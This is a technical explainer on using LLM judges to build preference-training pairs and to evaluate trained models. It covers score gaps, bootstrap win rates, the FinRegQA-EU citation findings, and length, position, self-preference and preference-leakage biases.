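Geng and colleagues (2025) propose the delta learning hypothesis, which is that improvement depends more on the difference between the two responses than on the quality of either one. If so, a pair of weak responses could improve a model that is better than both. Xu and colleagues support their best-and-worst rule by citing this hypothesis and an earlier comparison in which the rule beat other ways of pairing responses. But they can't test the hypothesis with their own data, because nearly all of their chosen responses were excellent.

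Pan and colleagues' results partly support the hypothesis. Training on pairs of a low-quality and a worst-quality response raised the win rate on AlpacaEval from 12.7% to 25.8%. Using the best responses as the chosen ones added another 10.7 points, so their quality clearly matters too. With a second set of prompts, from Open Assistant, the weak pairs raised the win rate only to 15.2% and lowered accuracy on IFEval's instructions from 74.3% to 66.5%. A real test of the hypothesis would also need chosen responses that are worse than what the model could already write, and it is unclear whether the "low" responses were.

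These studies suggest that a developer with a fixed budget should spend it on the chosen response first. The rejected response should score lower by more than the noise in the judge's scores, but be similar in length and format. Each study used a different scale, so no single threshold for the score gap applies across them. Training a small model on two or three versions of the data, each with a different minimum gap, is a more reliable way to set the threshold.

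### Ordered criteria instead of one gap

An overall score can hide a serious fault behind several minor strengths. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* instead compares legal answers on criteria in a fixed order, which depends on whether the supplied context is enough to answer the question.

Suppose that a tenant asks how much notice a lease requires, and that the extract supplied from the lease doesn't mention notice. One response declines to answer and explains what is missing. The other invents a period of 60 days. A judge might score them like this on a 10-point scale:

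| | Supported by the context | Completeness | Clarity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to answer | 9 | 2 | 7 | 18 |
| Invents 60 days | 1 | 9 | 9 | 19 |

The invented answer gets the higher total. With ordered criteria, the judge first checks whether the extract contains the answer. It doesn't, so the response that declines wins, and the judge doesn't compare completeness. If the extract did give the notice period, declining would be a fault. The judge would then compare the responses' faithfulness to the lease, and their completeness only if they were equally faithful.

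This ordering depends heavily on the first decision, because a mistake about what the context contains can reverse the label. That decision is difficult for judges, as o1's results on ContextualJudgeBench showed. Small random differences in scores can also decide the label. If one response scores 8.1 for faithfulness and the other 8.0, a strict order would prefer the first even if the second were much more complete, so the rule needs a margin within which two scores count as equal.

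When the judge applies criteria in order, the developer can record which criterion decided each pair and the gap on that criterion, because there is no single overall gap to plot. If conciseness decided most of the pairs, the model would mainly learn to write shorter answers, however carefully the judge had checked the facts.

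## Comparing the trained model with the base model

A judge can also measure the effect of training by scoring new answers from the base model and the trained model. Judges often favour longer answers and familiar styles, and training can change both the length and the style of a model's answers. The trained model can therefore score higher without being more accurate.

### Means, win rates and their uncertainty

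Both models answer the same held-out questions, with the same prompt and sampling settings. The judge scores the answers without labels showing which model wrote them, and a pairwise judge compares each pair in both orders. The same version of the judge has to score both models. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that newer releases of one judge were not reliably more accurate than older ones and that no judge was best on all three datasets. Base-model scores saved from an earlier judge are therefore a poor baseline, and scoring both models again together is safer.

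The result is usually a mean score difference or a win rate, and the two can disagree. Suppose that 100 questions give these invented results:

| Trained model's score minus base model's | Questions |
|---|---|
| +1.0 | 40 |
| 0 | 20 |
| −0.5 | 40 |

The mean score rises by (40 × 1.0 − 40 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.20 points. The win rate is 50% if each tie counts as half a win, and 40% if ties count as zero. The trained model wins as often as it loses, but its gains are twice as large as its losses. A developer should report both the mean change and the win rate, say how ties were counted, and read some of the answers that got worse.

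Resampling the questions, a method called the bootstrap, shows how far these numbers depend on which questions happened to be in the test:

1. Draw 100 questions at random from the 100, allowing repeats, and keep both models' scores for each question together.
2. Calculate the mean difference and the win rate for this new sample.
3. Repeat several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

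In the example, the range is about 0.07 to 0.33 for the mean difference and 41% to 59% for the win rate. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) pairs its results by question in this way. Neither range accounts for the judge's biases or the variation between training runs.

Detecting a small improvement requires many comparisons. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, calculated that a 90% chance of detecting a true win rate of 65% requires about 114 comparisons, while the same chance of detecting a true win rate of 55% requires about 1,050.

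### FinRegQA-EU: better scores, worse citations

In *FinRegQA-EU*, Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to answer questions about EU financial rules. Judges gave the highest score to the version whose citations matched the regulators' citations least well.

The questions came from the public question-and-answer pages of the European Banking Authority and the European Securities and Markets Authority. Two models with 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 and Apertus, answered 2,134 of them. Three judges from other model families (Qwen, Gemma and GLM) scored each answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness, topic coherence and citation quality. The judges had the regulator's official answer as a reference, but not the laws themselves.

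All three judges preferred the same answer for 858 questions. The researchers kept the 359 of these where at least one judge's overall scores for the two answers differed by 1.5 or more. Llama 3.3 wrote the chosen answer in 286 of these 359 pairs.

| Criterion | Average gap between chosen and rejected | Agreement between pairs of judges (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2.00 | 0.68 to 0.78 |
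| Completeness | 1.46 | 0.70 to 0.74 |
| Citation quality | 1.22 | 0.01 to 0.41 |
| Topic coherence | 0.93 | 0.40 to 0.56 |

These gaps are averages of absolute differences, so a pair whose rejected answer had the better citations raises the citation figure too.

The lowest agreement was between Qwen and GLM on citation quality, with an alpha of 0.014. This is probably partly because one judge scored more harshly than the other, which lowers alpha but cancels out in the gap between two scores from the same judge. But their weighted kappa, which is less affected by a difference in harshness, was also low, at 0.24.

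The researchers then put deliberate errors into the rejected answers. They changed the law or article in a citation, or added an invented citation or claim. For example, they changed a reference to Article 28(3) of one regulation to Article 28(3) of a directive on a related subject. The paper is inconsistent about where the errors went. One passage describes corrupting the preferred answer to make the rejected one, another describes corrupting the less-preferred answer, and in the worked example the chosen answer is the regulator's own. The paper also doesn't report the score gaps after the corruption.

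The small Llama model was trained on the pairs in four ways: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and two variants of DPO, Dr. DPO, which is designed to handle noisy labels, and GRPO (here Group Robust Preference Optimization), which is designed to handle groups of unequal difficulty. The same three judges scored the answers to 100 held-out questions. A program also extracted the citations from each answer and compared them with those in the official answer.

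| Model | Judge score | Win rate against base | Citation F1 | Citations per answer | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.959 | | 0.245 | not reported | not reported |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.281 | 0.68 | 0.181 | 5.11 | 300 |
| DPO | 2.085 | 0.49 | 0.229 | 1.59 | 237 |
| Dr. DPO | 2.074 | 0.50 | 0.223 | 1.93 | 223 |
| GRPO | 2.056 | 0.49 | 0.229 | 1.79 | 200 |

Supervised fine-tuning had clearly the highest judge score and win rate but the lowest citation F1. Rakhmasari and colleagues conclude that the judges wrongly treated a large number of citations as good evidence, and that most of the extra citations were invented.

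### What the FinRegQA-EU numbers support

Some of the reported gains don't match the scores. The base model's stated score is 1.959. Subtracting the reported gain from the trained model's score gives 1.959 for supervised fine-tuning (2.281 − 0.322) but 1.972 for DPO (2.085 − 0.113). The researchers also trained four more DPO models, each on one kind of error, and the same subtraction gives a base score between 1.968 and 1.974 for every model except the supervised one. Perhaps they scored the base model's answers more than once. The discrepancy is too small to affect the ranking, but the gain from training on swapped articles, reported as 0.016, would almost double to 0.030 if measured from 1.959.

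The paper also attributes supervised fine-tuning's lead almost entirely to citation quality, which rose by 0.42 points, although topic coherence rose more, by 0.53. Completeness rose by 0.31. Accuracy rose by only 0.02, so a developer who checked the score for each criterion separately would have had a warning before counting any citations.

With DPO, the mean rises while the win rate stays near one half. The model trained only on swapped laws is a more extreme case, as its mean rises by 0.053 but its win rate is 0.43. The paper doesn't make clear how ties count, so these models may have won more often than they lost. With 100 questions, a win rate of 0.49 also has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, but the win rate of 0.68 is clearly above one half.

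A low citation F1 does not by itself show that citations are invented. F1 combines precision, the share of an answer's citations that also appear in the official answer, with recall, the share of the official citations that the answer includes:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the regulator cites two provisions. An answer with two citations, one of them matching, has a precision, recall and F1 of 0.5. An answer with the same match and four other citations has a precision of 0.2, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.29. Those four citations may be invented, or they may be real provisions that the regulator didn't need to mention. Looking up each one in the law would show which.

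One of the paper's examples does support the researchers' concern. The question was whether a rule on customer authentication applies to an invoice paid from a credit line, and the official answer is yes. The fine-tuned model wrote 415 words with seven citations, misstated the rule, and concluded tentatively that authentication "should be applied". The GRPO model answered correctly in 24 words with one citation. The judges gave the longer answer the higher score for citation quality, although they were instructed to treat unsupported article references as errors.

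### Length

Longer answers give a judge more to credit and often look more thorough. Ansari and colleagues had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and rank one another's answers. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places out of eight, after controlling for which model wrote it. In simulated consultations with patients, the rise was between 1.7 and 3.0 places.

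Preferring a longer answer isn't always an error. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reports that human experts preferred longer answers more strongly than any of four LLM judges did on ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions. On SciArena, a larger set, people had no reliable preference for length, while Gemma and Qwen judges strongly favoured longer answers.

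If training makes answers longer, the judge's preference for length adds to the measured gain. Developers can estimate this part from the test itself:

$$s_{\text{trained}} - s_{\text{base}} = a + b\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{L_{\text{trained}}}{L_{\text{base}}}\right)$$

$s$ is the judge's score for an answer and $L$ is its length. Fitting the equation across all the questions gives $b$, the score change that goes with each doubling of length, and $a$, the estimated gain at equal length. Suppose that the trained model's answers are all 1.5 times as long and score 0.25 points higher. The current test can't estimate $b$ if every length ratio is the same, so this example uses a value of 0.3 from a similar earlier test. Length then accounts for $0.3 \times \log_2 1.5$, or about 0.18 points, which leaves an estimated gain of about 0.07 at equal length. The correction can also remove a real improvement,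 since some answers are longer because they contain more useful facts.

Another remedy is to make both models write to the same length. Asking them for a set length is often not enough. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of first drafts within 10% of a word target ranged from 7% for one model to 60% for another. The researchers used a program to count the words and return each draft to its model until the length was right.

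Length may explain less of the FinRegQA-EU result than it seems to. The paper prints "+38.1" beside the 300-word average for supervised fine-tuning, and this is apparently the change from the base model. If so, the base model averaged about 262 words, and the three preference-trained models gave shorter answers than the base model but scored higher.

### Citations

A citation suggests that an answer is backed by evidence, but a judge can't check this without the cited text. Hou and colleagues measured how citations affect preferences in 12,249 comparisons from SciArena and 169 from ResearchQA, controlling for length and content. The four LLM judges saw the citations but not the sources, while the human judges could open them.

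The judges did not generally reward a larger number of citations. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference between two SciArena answers had these effects on the chance of winning, in percentage points:

| Judge | More varied sources | More citations in total |
|---|---|---|
| People | +1.8 | −3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | no clear effect |
| Qwen 3 30B | +6.2 | no clear effect |
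| Skywork Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 |

All four judges had a stronger preference than people did for answers that drew on many different sources. This is another possible explanation for the FinRegQA-EU results, since an answer with five citations probably names more laws than an answer with two. But the FinRegQA-EU judges were different models and used a reference answer and an explicit score for citations, so they may have behaved differently. No FinRegQA-EU experiment varied the citations while keeping the rest of the answer fixed.

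On ResearchQA, people penalised answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list, by 10 points per standard deviation. The LLM judges didn't penalise these mismatches comparably, but they did penalise errors that Hou and colleagues introduced into the references themselves. Wrong years or scrambled titles lowered an answer's chance of winning by 6 to 20 points. Surprisingly, incorrect past years lowered it more than future years, which are obviously impossible. Moving web addresses to the wrong references lowered it by only 2 to 4 points.

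A trained model that adds plausible references can therefore gain points without providing better evidence. The most direct remedy is to check the citations separately. A program can test whether each cited document and article exists, and a judge given the cited passage can test whether the passage supports the claim. Reporting the number of citations per answer alongside their precision and recall shows whether the model is adding many irrelevant references.

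### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers beyond what their quality deserves. If the judge is the base model or a closely related model, it could favour the base model's answers and hide an improvement from training. Much of this preference may cancel out when both answers come from versions of the same model, but training can make one version's answers less familiar to the judge than the other's.

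A judge that picks its own answers 73% of the time may just write better answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, separate preference from quality with gold judgments, which are the combined verdicts of three unrelated models. In their formula, $\delta$ is the real difference in quality and $b$ is the judge's bias towards its own answer:

$$\text{self-preference} = \text{average of } \big[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\big]$$

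If $\delta$ and $b$ are both 0.5, the judge picks its own answer with probability 0.73, while an unbiased judge would pick it with probability 0.62. Self-preference therefore accounts for 0.11 of the 0.23 advantage over one half, and quality accounts for the other 0.12. On a sample of 300 comparisons, the gold judgments agreed with human annotators 74% of the time, and the win rates for each pair of models were within 3 points of the human ones.

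Chen and colleagues compared five models from before and after post-training, which is close to the comparison a developer makes. Each version judged its own answers against those of the other, with these results for the three smaller models:

| Judge | Its own win rate by its own verdict | By the gold judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 43.8% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 82.0% | 81.8% |
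| Gemma 2 9B, before | 33.6% | 16.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, after | 90.8% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, before | 16.8% | 27.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, after | 68.1% | 72.5% |

A judge that picks at random chooses its own answers 50% of the time, so a weak judge with bad answers scores high on this measure even if it has no preference for them. The self-preference of almost 26 points in the first Llama row could therefore reflect weak judging. The same problem affects the researchers' finding that rewriting all answers in one style reduces self-preference. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge compared with its 70-billion-parameter relative, the measured bias fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, but the judge picked its own answers about as often after the rewriting (49.8%) as before (49.5%). The measured bias fell because the gold win rate rose from 30.8% to 42.6%.

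Ansari and colleagues only partly avoid this problem, but their judges are much stronger. They compare the rank a judge gives its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges give that answer. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, 2.94 places, and a small Qwen model had the smallest, 0.32.

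Claude Opus 5 favoured its own answers by 0.97 places. This was close to the largest bias possible, because the other judges already placed those answers at about 2.0 on average. Opus ranked its answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, mostly because they were good, so a judge's raw win rate for its own answers is a poor measure of bias. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that a common measure of preference for a model's own family correlated at 0.95 with the quality of the family's answers. After correction, four open model families still favoured their own answers by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

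Hiding the models' names from the judges does little to reduce the bias. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. Removing the scoring criteria also left it almost unchanged. The judges therefore probably respond to style or to shared ideas about what a good answer contains. The study's physician review was unfinished, so it is still unknown which judges' rankings were closest to expert opinion.

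The best remedy is a judge unrelated to both the base model and the models that supplied its training data. With a panel, developers can leave out the related judges. *CoEval* (2026) did this for every model it tested. No ranking changed, and no score moved by more than 0.016. The choice of judges can matter more in individual comparisons. In tests by Awuni and colleagues, the panel's make-up changed 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel balanced between model families.

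### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model trained on text the judge wrote. This bias, called preference leakage, inflates the measured effect of training because only the trained model has learned the judge's style.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the copies against one another. The leakage score measures how much better a judge rates its own student than the other judge does:

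$$\text{leakage} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii} - A_i}{A_i} + \frac{W_{jj} - A_j}{A_j}\right), \qquad A_i = \frac{W_{ii} + W_{ij}}{2}$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the win rate that judge $j$ gives the student of model $i$, and $A_i$ is that student's average win rate from the two judges. If each student gets a 60% win rate from its own judge and 40% from the other, both averages are 50% and the leakage score is 20%.

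With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. A second student model gave the same pattern, so leakage does not always occur when the judge generated the training data. GPT-4o and Llama may have had similar preferences.

Using a model related to the data generator as the judge is safer than using the generator itself, but not always safe. The score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% with judges from the same series and to 2.8% with older judges from the same families. It stayed at about 20% when the training data came from a model that had learned from the judge, so developers need to know where their data originally came from.

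DPO produced a leakage score of only 5.2%. That may understate the leakage in many pipelines, because the large models only picked the better of two existing responses and wrote none of the training text. If a model related to the judge also writes the chosen responses, leakage could be closer to the 23.6% for supervised fine-tuning, though Li and colleagues didn't test this.

The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the students had picked up recognisable habits. Rewriting the answers to remove stylistic differences reduced the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting differences reduced it to 9.8%.

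Telling the judge to avoid the bias did not help. In a separate test on human-labelled comparisons, a correction based on held-out examples reduced the gap between errors in favour of related models and errors against them from 17.8 to 7.3 points. Using an unrelated judge from the start is simpler, and comparing its result with the original judge's gives an estimate of the leakage.

### When the judge can read the article

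Some biases persist even when the judge can see the evidence. Zarei and colleagues gave four judges 200 science articles from *The Guardian*, together with pairs of summaries written by four models. Because the judges always saw the article, the study can show which biases remain but not how much the article reduces them.

The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons in which the judge chose a winner, although it was only about 13 words longer on average. After the word-count program made the lengths nearly equal, the longer summary won 57%. A few extra words in a short summary can add an important fact, so without human labels it is unclear how much of the 74% was bias.

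**Position bias remained after lengths were equalised, and it depended on where the article was.** Swapping the order of the summaries reversed the preference for 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout. The judges usually favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs when the article came first, but for only 7% when it came last. The trained model can therefore appear to have improved just because its summary is always next to the article.

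**GPT-OSS-120b, the only model that both wrote and judged summaries, showed no sign of self-preference.** The win rate it gave its own summaries was within 1.5 points of the rate from the other three judges, whereas other judges differed from the consensus by up to 15 points on some models. This result covers only one model and summaries of equal length, so it doesn't contradict the results on clinical questions. The article may have helped prevent self-preference, or equal length may have removed some of the cues it depends on.

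Zarei and colleagues reduced the effect of position by having judges write a separate analysis of each summary before comparing them, and by allowing them to call the summaries equal. Together, these changes reduced disagreement between the two presentation orders by 44% to 65%. However, the judges also chose a winner less often. They found the summaries equal in both orders in more than half of the comparisons and consistently preferred one in only 9% to 29%. A developer using this method therefore needs more questions to detect a small improvement.

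Most of the remaining disagreement was about which summary contained the more important information. The median disagreement rate was 43% for this criterion and 4% for fluency. A judge can check facts against the article, but which facts belong in a summary is still a matter of opinion.

### When the judge also built the training pairs

If the same judge labels the training pairs and grades the result, its mistakes affect both training and evaluation. Suppose a judge gives an answer an extra half point for ending with a summary, which readers find useless. More of the chosen responses will then end with one. If training raises the share of such answers from 20% to 80%, the trained model's average score rises by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 points without any improvement. The bootstrap will give a narrow range around 0.3, and adding test questions will narrow it further without removing the bias.

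In FinRegQA-EU, the same three judges selected the chosen answers and scored the final models. The judges came from different families than the Llama models, which reduced self-preference but did not stop them from rewarding the habits they had selected for. The citation program, which was not used to select the chosen answers, revealed this problem.

*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* describes the same risk in search systems. If the relevant documents are defined as the top 20 results from BM25, a keyword-ranking method, then BM25 gets a perfect score even if users find those results unhelpful. The article also notes that human assessment often confirms improvements made with a judge's help. Using a judge to build the pairs is therefore reasonable, but its score for the trained model needs confirmation from a source that played no part in the training.

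Different checks reveal different problems:

| Independent check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A judge from an unrelated family | Habits that only the original judge rewards | Errors and preferences that judges share |
| A program, such as unit tests or a citation lookup | Wrong results behind a convincing answer | Anything without a fixed rule |
| A judge that also has the source text, in the two-by-two test | Claims that the source doesn't support | Preferences for length, position or style |
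| Blind comparison by people | Preferences shared by all the LLM judges | Small improvements, unless the sample is large |

If the gain is 0.3 under the original judge and 0.05 under an unrelated judge on the same scale, most of it probably comes from biases specific to the original judge. Agreement between the two judges is weaker evidence that the gain is real, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may share biases. A panel of judges doesn't solve this if the developer also used the panel to build the preference pairs.

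Human raters should compare the trained model's answers with the base model's. The judge may have agreed well with human ratings of the base model's answers, but the trained model has since learned what that judge rewards, including things that people don't value. In Zhou's mathematics experiment, for example, the judge came to accept many more answers while the share of correct ones barely changed. A random sample of the test questions gives a fair estimate of the human win rate. Reading the answers with the largest score gains is also a quick way to find out what the judge has been rewarding.
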